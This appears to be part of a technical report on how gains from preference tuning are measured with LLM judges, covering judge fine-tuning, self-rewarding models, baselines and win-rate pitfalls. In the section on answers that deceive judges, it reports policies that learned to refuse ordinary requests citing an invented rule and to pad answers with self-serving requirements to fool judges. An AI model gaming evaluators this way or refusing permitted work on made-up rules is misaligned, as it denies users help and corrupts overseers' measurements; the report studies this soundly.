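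The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. Liu and colleagues used the judges to train policies from three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps. Both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies on held-out prompts.

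Before any policy training, the fine-tuned judges looked similar in how well they agreed with the gold judge. The table gives this agreement on 738 test examples as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 0.878 | Rises, then falls |
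| 14B, non-reasoning, given the gold judge's criteria for each prompt | 0.897 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.851 | Stays low or falls |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Stays low or falls |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge first | 0.859 | Climbs to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge first | 0.893 | Climbs to a high level |

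The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often than a 4B reasoning judge did, but policies trained against the 14B judge did poorly, while those trained against the 4B judge ended with high gold scores. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than 0.01 in their agreement with the gold judge and also led to opposite results. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to what a policy will learn from it.

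With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually reached the maximum training score of 9 while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried KL penalties at four strengths with the 14B judge, and none helped, which matches the 2022 result.

They also tested an ordinary Qwen3-4B reasoning model as the training judge, without fine-tuning it for judging. This is closer to common practice, since many developers use a judge as released. The training score rose quickly, but the gold score improved only a little. Reporting the training judge's score would have greatly overstated the gain.

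### Answers that deceive the judges

The high gold scores from reasoning judges were also misleading. They rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which suggested that the policies had discovered a new way to score well. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It consistently refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them, and added text that presented the refusal as correct.

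The gold judge's instructions already required it to mark down answers written to manipulate the score. Liu and colleagues rewrote those instructions to target this trick, but the judge still gave the answers high scores.

The trick also worked with a different judge on Arena-Hard-V2, the public benchmark that succeeded Arena-Hard. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared the policy's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative writing set and those of o3-mini on the hard prompts set. The scores below include the benchmark's statistical adjustment for style.

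| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a 4B reasoning judge that scores single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The exact gain is unknown because the results don't include the starting checkpoint. But nearly all of the apparent gain must be false, because an eight-billion-parameter model that refuses to write essays outscored Gemini 2.5 on creative writing, while a related model almost nine times its size scored 36.4%.

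The policy trained on pairwise comparisons misled the judge in a different way, by adding requirements to the task that its own answer happened to meet. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and penalise the other answer for missing them. Without the style adjustment, this policy scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts. The adjustment reduced those scores, but the eight-billion-parameter model still scored level with o3.

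This experiment had the safeguards a careful paper would describe. The evaluation judge was separate from the training judge and much stronger than both that judge and the policy. A second evaluation judge, using different prompts and a different format, also gave the policy a high score. A stronger, separate evaluation judge is therefore not enough protection. In the error model, $b$ had risen for all the judges at once, so swapping one for another would have seemed to confirm the gain.

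A likely reason is that the reasoning judges copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. A policy trained against such a judge would learn tricks that also work on the gold judge. When a judge learned from scores alone, the policy found weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, and the falling gold score made this visible. If this is right, making the training judge more like the evaluation judge doesn't stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses, but the evaluation score no longer falls when it does.

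That does not fully explain why GPT-4.1 was deceived, because GPT-4.1 was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses, as related judges share preferences in preference leakage. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over the benchmark's other default judge, Gemini 2.5, because its versions are more clearly fixed. Their result does not show whether a judge from another developer would also have been deceived.

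Not every run ended this way. The Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B policies didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard-V2, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the base models. Policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning judge scored lower with the gold judge as training went on, though the decline was less severe than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size. The 8B judge averaged 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict in the main experiment. When it used about 200 tokens, the policies trained with it scored lower with the gold judge, and with about 43 they scored lower still.

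The training was also long and gave the policy many chances to try new answers. DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives the policy less room to explore, because it learns only from answers a model has already written. This form of DPO is probably less prone to elaborate deception, but Aouad and colleagues note that earlier work found the same rise and fall in quality with methods that use no separate reward model. The danger should grow when developers repeat DPO on fresh answers.

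Reading the answers exposed the problem, because a refusal is easy to tell apart from an essay. The gap between 89.6% on creative writing and 39.1% on hard prompts was another clue, although the pairwise policy showed no such gap.

Training on the evaluation judge's preferences doesn't always produce the highest score. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tuned the same policy on preferences from either GPT-4o or their own 32B judge, and GPT-4o scored both resulting models on AlignBench. The policy's score rose from 7.20 to 7.40 with GPT-4o's preferences and to 7.60 with the 32B judge's. But the 32B judge had learned from GPT-4o's judgments, so the two judges were not independent. Differences of 0.2 points are also small compared with the noise that Anand measured on MT-Bench.

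### Policies that judge themselves

Some methods drop the separate training judge and have the policy grade its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) set out the best-known version in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. This gave the first version of the model, which then went through the following steps:

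1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy graded each answer out of 5, three times, and the grades were averaged.
4. The highest- and lowest-graded answers formed a pair for DPO, and tied answers were discarded.

Training on 3,964 such pairs produced the second version, which then generated and graded the 6,942 pairs used to train the third. The "three iterations" are therefore one round of supervised fine-tuning and two rounds of preference tuning.

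| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval, relative to the first version | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

GPT-4 also compared successive versions on 256 prompts. The second version beat the first on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, and the third beat the second on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The rest were ties.

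These gains are hard to interpret because the answers also grew longer. The AlpacaEval scores are raw win rates, which the judge's preference for longer answers may have inflated. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged this and said they had not established whether the policy was exploiting its own grading. Gains were small in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

Three of the authors also compared each version with a supervised baseline on 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. Later versions had a larger advantage, which supports the direction of the gain. But with 50 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is about 14 points, so the comparison provides little information about the size of the gain.

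The model improved less as a judge than as a writer. The human-derived grading examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-training together added only 3 points. Yuan and colleagues also used Claude 2 to decide when to stop each round of training, so the process was not entirely self-contained.

### Why the gains stop

Later work found that models soon stop improving when they judge their own answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, took two models already tuned with DPO and used the reward implicit in DPO's formula to grade new answers. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 8.0 and 9.4 points. But performance dropped at the third iteration, both for this method and for a version that prompted the model to grade its own answers. Chen and colleagues add that earlier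 methods had improved for at most three iterations.

The limit of three iterations is approximate. Unlike the self-rewarding model, these models had already been through DPO before the first iteration, so three iterations represent different amounts of preference tuning. The evidence also comes from a few models and small runs.

Length bias is one likely cause of the decline. With the unmodified implicit reward, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. Each round would teach the policy to write longer answers, which it would then grade in the next round. Chen and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward, after which the winning answers were on average 21 characters shorter than the losing ones. They also mixed some of the original preference data into each round to limit the damage from wrong grades.

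Another possible cause is a judge that doesn't improve. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a successor method, Meta-Rewarding, based on this diagnosis. If the policy improves but its judging does not, the feedback stops being informative and the policy starts to exploit it. Meta-Rewarding therefore also has the model grade its own judgments and trains it on those grades.

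In their 2022 work on proxies, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. But each new reward model would learn from fresh human feedback on the policy's latest answers. A self-judging policy doesn't get this feedback, so there is no reason to expect the same benefit.

A simple model shows how the process can converge without improving anything. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines the self-reward as the log-probability the policy assigns to its own answer. Putting that reward into the RLHF solution from the start of this report, with $\beta = 1$, squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%. The first answer rises to 69% after one round,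 84% after two, and 96% after three. Further rounds would change little, and the result would be the same whether the favoured answer was right or wrong.

This helps if the policy's most likely answer is usually its best one. It only roughly describes self-rewarding training, where the model writes out a grade that can differ from the answer's probability.

### Giving the self-judge a reference answer

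A reference answer gives a self-judging policy some outside information. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, answered 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts at a cost of about $40. The policies first learned to imitate those answers. Each policy then wrote five answers to every prompt and judged all ten pairs, using DeepSeek-V3's answer as a reference. The best and worst answers became a training pair for DPO.

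The table gives length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and scores on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Stage or training judge | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval / Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval / Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0% / 27.1% | 14.4% / 23.4% |
| After imitating DeepSeek-V3 | 53.9% / 42.2% | 48.8% / 56.5% |
| Then DPO, self-judged without a reference | 67.5% / 53.8% | 65.1% / 71.8% |
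| Then DPO, self-judged with a reference | 73.1% / 58.7% | 70.0% / 74.1% |
| Then DPO, judged by the reward model ArmoRM | 73.9% / 58.6% | 66.8% / 72.2% |

The last three rows start from the imitation stage. References added between 2.3 and 4.9 points on Arena-Hard and about 5 on AlpacaEval, and made self-judging perform as well as a dedicated reward model of similar size. All four differences are positive, which is some evidence of a real benefit, but each is smaller than Anand's one-judge floors of about 10 points. The gains from self-judging itself, 11.6 to 16.3 points, exceed those floors.

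Most of Llama's improvement on AlpacaEval came from imitating DeepSeek, which contributed 28.9 of the 48.1 points between the original model and the final one. Self-judging contributed 13.6 and the references 5.6. Shi and colleagues therefore call the method "semi-self-improvement".

Better judging probably explains some of the references' benefit. On five datasets with human labels, references written by GPT-4o raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 72.3% to 77.5%. In training, the benefit was greatest in coding and mathematics, where a reference can supply the judge with an answer it lacks.

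Some of the gain may instead come from answers that sound more like the reference. Shi and colleagues also trained a Llama policy using ROUGE, which counts overlapping words and phrases, instead of a judge. This raised the Arena-Hard score from 42.2% to 52.1%, close to the 53.8% from self-judging without a reference. On AlpacaEval, ROUGE added only 2.5 points, so word overlap accounts for much less of the gain there.

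When the reference answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek, using them in Llama's self-judged training raised its score by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard and is closely related to GPT-4o-mini, so preference leakage may have contributed to the larger gain.

References might also make it harder for a policy to deceive the judge in the way Liu and colleagues found, because a refusal looks nothing like a good reference answer. But giving the 14B judge written criteria for each prompt did not stop policies from exploiting it. Shi and colleagues ran only one round of DPO, so their results don't establish whether a reference-guided judge would remain reliable under longer training or let self-judging policies improve beyond the third iteration.

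## Comparison with the model's own starting checkpoint

Researchers who let a policy judge itself usually measure its progress against its own earlier versions. Many other preference-tuning papers similarly report how often the tuned model beats its starting checkpoint in a direct comparison, so any win rate above 50% counts as a gain. This comparison is a good way to test whether training moved the model toward outputs the judge rates higher, but it doesn't reliably show how good the model has become, and the size of the gain depends heavily on how good the checkpoint was.

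### What the comparison does well

The tuned model and its checkpoint have the same architecture, size and pretraining, so differences between their answers come from the tuning or from random sampling. Comparing them also shows when tuning harms the model. When Najafi and Fyshe applied DPO to a model with 135 million parameters, its win rate over the checkpoint never rose above 16.3%. Comparing DPO only with their own method would have shown that DPO lost, but not that it had made the model worse.

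A direct match is also more precise than subtracting two scores. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a sampling error of about 4.4 points either way. If two separate scores each have that error, their difference has an error of up to 6.2 points. Using the same prompts and opponent for both scores reduces the error in the difference, but the direct match needs half as many judge calls.

The advantage grows when the external opponent is much stronger than the policy. Suppose the checkpoint beats a strong model on 10% of prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a tuned policy that beats the checkpoint 55% of the time would beat the strong model only 12% of the time. The researcher would then have to detect a 2-point gain with an error of up to 3.9 points, instead of a 5-point lead with an error of 4.4. Developers of small models therefore have good reason to prefer their own checkpoint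 as the opponent.

As a rule of thumb, Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, calls a win rate over the SFT model "meaningful" above 55% and "strong" above 65%, measured on at least 500 prompts. With 500 prompts, the lower threshold is just outside the sampling error, so a policy no better than its checkpoint would pass it about once in 80 attempts. If a researcher tried ten such policies and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is about 12%.

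The rule is worse at detecting real gains of that size. A policy with a true win rate of 55% would score above 54.4%, the edge of the sampling error, only about 61% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 785 prompts. Roitman also asks for swapped answer orders and confidence intervals. Swapping matters because, by Anand's estimate, always showing the tuned answer first could add 4.3 points, most of the 5-point margin.

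The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. *AD4EDU* (2026), a benchmark for audio descriptions of university lectures, compared an SFT model with its DPO-tuned version on 150 lecture moments. In two comparisons, the 95% intervals for the SFT model's win rate were 38.7% to 71.1% and 46.7% to 78.1%. These margins of about 16 points either way are twice what 150 independent prompts would give. The intervals account for similarities between moments from the same lecture and exclude moments on which the judge reached no decision. Both intervals include 50%, so the experiment doesn't show whether DPO helped or hurt.

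### No absolute level

A model's win rate over its starting checkpoint does not show how good either one is. Najafi and Fyshe tested four model sizes, which makes this clear. The table gives the best win rate at each size, the method that achieved it, and the same model's average accuracy on ten tests of language understanding and reasoning.

| Model | Method | Win rate over its own checkpoint | Average accuracy on ten tests |
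|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | MMPO | 68.1% | 34.1% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | DPO | 71.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | MMPO | 67.3% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | DPO | 64.5% | 57.4% |

The largest model has the lowest win rate and by far the highest accuracy. Ranking the models by win rate would place one with 360 million parameters above one more than twenty times its size.

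Meng and colleagues trained and released the 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, which scored 6.2% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. If the judges in the two papers had the same preferences, the tuned model's 64.5% win rate over that checkpoint would correspond to only about 11% against GPT-4 Turbo.

Najafi and Fyshe fine-tuned the SmolLM2 models themselves to make their starting checkpoints, because the public instruction-tuned versions had already been through DPO. This was the right choice for isolating the effect of preference tuning, but the win rate against those checkpoints doesn't show whether the tuned model is better than the public version.

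### Wins that don't add up

Papers on iterative training often compare each version with the one before it. Inferring a large overall improvement from a win in every round requires the judge's preferences to be transitive, meaning that if B beats A and C beats B, then C beats A. The Bradley–Terry model makes a stronger assumption, that the size of each win can be predicted from the others. The odds multiply, so two successive wins at odds of 2 to 1 imply odds of 4 to 1 between the last version and the first.

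The inference can fail even with a perfect judge. Suppose the prompts are split equally among code, advice and fiction, and the judge correctly grades every answer from 1 to 3. The fixed opponent in the last column always earns a 2, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Version | Code | Advice | Fiction | Win rate over previous version | Win rate over starting checkpoint | Win rate over fixed opponent |
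|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | – | 50% |
| First iteration | 2 | 3 | 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Second iteration | 3 | 1 | 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Third iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 66.7% | 50% | 50% |

The third iteration and the starting checkpoint are equally good on all three kinds of prompt, even though each iteration beats the previous one on two-thirds of prompts, which is above Roitman's threshold for a strong result. Multiplying the odds would predict that the third iteration beats the checkpoint 89% of the time. Each round of training gained one point on two kinds of prompt and lost two points on the third, a different kind each round, so the changes cancelled out. The win rates hid this because they count wins without regard to size. Comparison with the original checkpoint would have exposed the problem at the second iteration, and comparison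 with the fixed opponent would have exposed it at the first.

Real judges can also create cycles, because their verdicts on three answers to the same prompt can be inconsistent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this on AlpacaEval's instructions with 20 models. They showed the judge each pair of answers twice in each order, averaged the results, and treated an average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. They counted a set of three verdicts as non-transitive if it formed a cycle or if its ties contradicted its wins, for example when A beat B and B beat C but A only tied with C.

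GPT-4 Turbo's judgments were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when it compared three models of clearly different strength, and on 8.5% when the three models were similar. The increase matters for preference tuning because successive versions of a model are often close in strength. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the share was between 20.9% and 22.9% whichever models it compared.

The difference between the two judges depends largely on the tie rule. Without it, the share fell to between 0.3% and 2.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and between 0.3% and 2.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo often preferred an answer only because of its position, so averaging the two orders produced many near-ties, which the rule turned into contradictions. Xu and colleagues also used a continuous measure that needs no tie rule. It compares each preference with the one implied by the other two under Bradley–Terry.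 By this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo was about twice as inconsistent as GPT-4 Turbo. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, since one that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly transitive.

Across whole models, the problem was milder. Xu and colleagues found no complete cycle among the 20 models when they averaged both answer orders. When they used a single judgment per pair, with the answers in random order, they found one in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Smaller inconsistencies remained even after averaging both orders. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time. That four-point difference is not much more than the sampling error on 805 prompts, but it is close to the 5-point margin that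 Roitman calls meaningful.

These departures affected the rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Some of that movement is probably noise between closely matched models, which would change places even if the judge were perfectly consistent. Their remedy is a tournament that compares every model with every other.

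In the test with three similar models, asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason before deciding made it less sensitive to answer order but raised the number of instructions on which its preferences were non-transitive from 68 to 153 out of 805. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, as in rock-paper-scissors. Swapping the order of the answers removes position bias but can't remove this inconsistency.

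A full cycle over three rounds of training is therefore possible but unlikely with a good judge and swapped orders. A more realistic risk is that the total improvement is smaller than the round-by-round wins suggest. The self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues allows a rough check. Counting ties as half a win, the second version of the model beat the first on 71.9% of prompts, and the third beat the second on 67.6%. Multiplying the odds predicts that the third would beat the first on about 84%, but the AlpacaEval 2 scores of the first and third versions imply only about 70%. These external scores confirm that the model improved according to the judge, but by less than the direct comparisons predict. The two evaluations used different prompts, which could explain part of the gap.

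The choice of baseline can change the apparent direction of an effect. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares an original model, a version fine-tuned on curated answers, and a third version that was also tuned with DPO. Against the original model, the DPO version won 45.8% of judgments and lost 12.7%, but its win rate was slightly below that of the version without DPO, which makes DPO look slightly harmful. When the DPO version was compared directly with its starting checkpoint, the fine-tuned version, it was slightly ahead.

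The lead in the direct match was not statistically significant, so it does not prove a non-transitive preference. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* offers the plausible explanation that DPO made answers worse on some prompts and better on more. If DPO worsened an answer to a prompt that both versions had previously answered well, that would count fully against the DPO version in the match with the original model, where it could turn a win into a defeat. Small improvements to answers that already beat the original would add nothing to that score, but they would produce wins in the direct match.

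### A weak starting point

A poor starting checkpoint makes any later training look better, as Meng and colleagues' results with Llama-3-8B and Gemma showed. This can also happen within a single model family if a researcher puts little effort into the supervised stage.

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, took more care than most. They trained Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 Medium on data about safety and helpfulness. Before any preference tuning, they tried several learning rates and training lengths for the supervised stage and kept the best checkpoint. They then searched over settings for DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their length-adjusted version of DPO. A small reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers, and the answer with the higher score won.

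At its best settings, DPO beat the starting checkpoint on 60.7% of prompts. The paper lists SimPO's result as 5.0% higher and LN-DPO's as 2.1% higher. If these are relative increases, as the caption suggests, SimPO beat the checkpoint on 63.7% of prompts and LN-DPO on 62.0%. The odds against the checkpoint then predict the result of each match between two methods. For SimPO and DPO, the calculation is

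$$\frac{0.637/0.363}{0.637/0.363 + 0.607/0.393} \approx 0.532.$$

Ahrabian and colleagues also ran these matches directly, which makes the prediction testable.

| Match | Predicted win rate for the first method | Measured win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO against DPO | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| SimPO against LN-DPO | 51.9% | 52.4% |
| LN-DPO against DPO | 51.3% | 50.2% |

SimPO won 51.1% of its comparisons with DPO, lost 47.5%, and tied the rest. The predictions are within about 1.5 points of the measurements, so in this experiment the results of some comparisons predict others reasonably well. If the 5.0% were instead an increase in percentage points, SimPO's predicted win rate against DPO would be 55.4%, which fits less well.

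As in the Gemma experiment, DPO alone achieves most of SimPO's gain over the checkpoint. The 63.7% win rate is a fair measure of the gain from preference tuning here, but not of the gain from choosing SimPO over DPO.

A worse starting checkpoint can make the gains from preference tuning look larger. Suppose Ahrabian and colleagues had skipped the search in the supervised stage and started from a checkpoint that loses to their actual one on 60% of prompts. If preference tuning still led to equally good final models, DPO's win rate over the checkpoint would rise from 60.7% to about 70%, and SimPO's from 63.7% to about 73%. Both methods would then pass Roitman's threshold for a strong result, even though their answers would be no better. In practice, a worse start may also lead to a worse final model, so these win rates are close to the highest that a checkpoint of this kind could produce.

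The same gain can also be measured against the dataset's preferred answers, which the DPO model beat on 77.1% of prompts. A Bradley–Terry model implies that the starting checkpoint would already have beaten those answers on about 69%, which puts the gain from DPO at about 8 points.

The reward model used as the judge may well be weak, too. Ahrabian and colleagues chose it partly for its small size and kept it after better ones had come out, because the experiments already needed roughly 86,000 hours of GPU time. They didn't measure its accuracy on Phi-3's answers. A preference for long answers probably doesn't explain SimPO's small lead, since its answers were 22.9% shorter than DPO's on average. The good match between predicted and measured win rates isn't evidence that the judge is accurate, because a reward model with consistent but mistaken preferences would also produce it.

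### Understated baselines in reasoning research

A researcher can also understate a good checkpoint's performance by testing it badly. The best evidence of this comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answers. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that researchers often give the trained model many attempts at each problem, and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, but give the base model far fewer attempts.

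Scoring the two checkpoints with different numbers of attempts can produce a large apparent gain even when the model has not improved. A model that solves a problem on 30% of independent attempts scores 30% with one attempt and 83% with five, if at least one must succeed. Comparing the model with itself under those two rules would show an apparent gain of 53 points.

Tu and colleagues cite several groups that found that gains shrink or disappear when both models get the same number of attempts. They also cite a 2025 post by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*.

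Their own re-evaluation provides more limited evidence about baselines, because its main results include new scores for the trained models but not for their starting checkpoints. They ran seven trained models under the same rules, averaged 32 single attempts per problem, and compared the results with the published scores.

| Trained model | Test | Published score | Score under common rules | Difference |
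|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 30.9% | +15.8 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3% | 31.5% | +7.9 |
| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 66.5% | +6.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 51.6% | −1.6 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | Minerva | 48.0% | 39.3% | +8.7 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3% | 85.7% | −6.4 |

Across all 14 comparisons, eight published scores were too high and six too low, with a median difference of about 1.3 points. The errors therefore don't all favor the trained models, but a researcher who takes the checkpoint's score from one paper and the trained model's from another can easily find a false gain of several points. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, and Tu and colleagues estimate that changing the random seed and sampling settings alone moves scores by 3 to 5 points either way.

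A starting model may also score badly because it gives no answer that the software can read. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no readable answer to 2,492, while a reasoning model of the same size and family left only 63 without one. Their accuracy on the questions both attempted was almost identical, at 17.4% and 17.1%, so any rise in the overall score would come from answering more questions. Answering more questions explains only part of the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1. The number of unanswered questions fell from 480 to 81, but accuracy on the questions both attempted also rose, from 27.5% to 34.6%.

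Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested whether unfamiliarity with a task explains poor baseline scores. They gave the starting model and its tuned versions the same brief, two-step preparation before the test. The first step used reinforcement learning on a single labelled problem to teach the expected format. In the second, the model answered each benchmark question several times, and training rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority, without using the correct answers.

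Before this preparation, published versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the starting model. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, and the prepared starting model beat several tuned versions. The results were similar across two model sizes and four sets of mathematics problems, and in additional tests on Llama models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model's answers, kept its lead, so the method doesn't simply make all models equal.

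One reason for caution about the 27-point figure is that the published scores come from several papers, so part of the original gap may reflect different test conditions. Another is that training on the test questions might help a model recall problems it saw in pretraining. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given only the first 80% of each problem's text, could correctly answer 58% of the problems in MATH-500 but none in the newer AIME 2025. Recall is unlikely to explain everything, because the gaps were also small on AIME 2024 and 2025 combined, and the models that Wang and Heckel prepared on half of MATH-500 scored almost as well on the other half.

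The third reason is that the prepared model is no longer the original baseline, since it has been through reinforcement learning too. A user who downloaded the original would still get the lower score. The experiment shows that training that takes little compute can produce much the same gain as the published methods, but it doesn't show that the gain was imaginary. Whether the published gains are overstated depends on the claim, because a model can score 27 points more without reasoning better.

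All of this evidence applies to preference tuning only by analogy. An answer in the wrong format scores zero on an automatically checked mathematics test, but a judge can still read it and give credit for its content. Preference-tuning papers also normally compare one answer from each model, so a mismatch in the number of attempts is less likely. When the aim of tuning is better tone and format, learning the expected format is part of the benefit.

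Some of the same errors can still occur. A checkpoint may produce rambling or truncated answers if the researcher uses the wrong prompt template, too short a length limit, or sampling settings chosen for the tuned model. A judge would mark such answers down, which would inflate the tuned model's measured gain. Part of the gain may also come from a much simpler method than preference tuning. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, most of Llama's gain on AlpacaEval 2 came from imitating DeepSeek-V3's answers, and a researcher who measured from the original model could have attributed all of it to preference tuning. A useful control is therefore to give the checkpoint a simple alternative treatment, such as further fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone.

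### Matching a model against itself

A direct match is based on the assumption that two equally good models would each score 50%. Researchers can test this by having the checkpoint answer every prompt twice and running the two sets of answers through the full evaluation. This parity check requires one extra evaluation and no training. It can reveal faults in how the evaluation handles ties, answer order or unreadable verdicts, but not a judge's bias towards the tuned style, because both sets of answers have the same style.

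Wang and colleagues, who trained models through the spy game, are among the few who report comparing an untrained model with itself. With GPT-4o as judge, untrained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B averaged 51.7% and 51.8% against themselves across five summarisation benchmarks. With Gemini-3.5-Flash as judge, they averaged 52.3% and 52.0%.

These averages are close to 50%, but all ten summarisation scores from each judge were above 50%. Random error should put about half of them below, so the evaluation probably has a small bias in favour of whichever set of answers it treats as the model under test. Wang and colleagues conclude that judging each pair in both orders removed most of the position bias. But judging in both orders should have removed all of the average effect of position, so the remaining bias may have another cause, perhaps the treatment of ties or different sampling settings for the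 two sets of answers.

Measuring gains from the untrained Qwen3-4B's win rate of 51.7%, instead of from 50%, makes little difference to the paper's main result, an average win rate of 73.9% for the trained model on summarisation. It matters more for small gains. R-Zero, a rival training method, scored 51.9% with the same starting model, which would look like a slight improvement over 50% but is about the same as the untrained model's score.

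The same correction weakens one of the paper's secondary claims. Wang and colleagues tested whether training on creative writing also improves summarisation, and treated any win rate above 50% as a sign that it does.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B trained on creative writing | Untrained Qwen3-4B against itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | 56.1% | 51.2% | +4.9 |
| Multi-News | 55.4% | 52.1% | +3.3 |
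| QMSum | 52.7% | 52.4% | +0.3 |
| VCSum | 51.8% | 51.8% | 0.0 |
| SAMSum | 52.9% | 50.9% | +2.0 |

The average gain falls from 3.8 to 2.1 points. On QMSum and VCSum, the trained model did no better against the untrained model than the untrained model did against itself.

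## Replications under equal conditions

Researchers can handicap a rival method as well as a starting checkpoint, usually without meaning to. This happens when they try many settings for the new method but run the rival with the values from its original paper or a library's defaults. Part of the new method's lead then comes from the extra tuning. The *ξ-DPO* experiment showed that a single badly chosen setting can decide which method looks better.

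Other researchers can check a published lead by rerunning the released code or models. This tests whether the scores are repeatable, but it also repeats any unfairness in the original comparison. Retuning every method with the same effort compares each one at its best, but takes much more work. Holding all settings fixed and changing only the loss takes less work and isolates the effect of the loss, but may favour whichever loss suits the shared settings.

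### How much DPO depends on its settings

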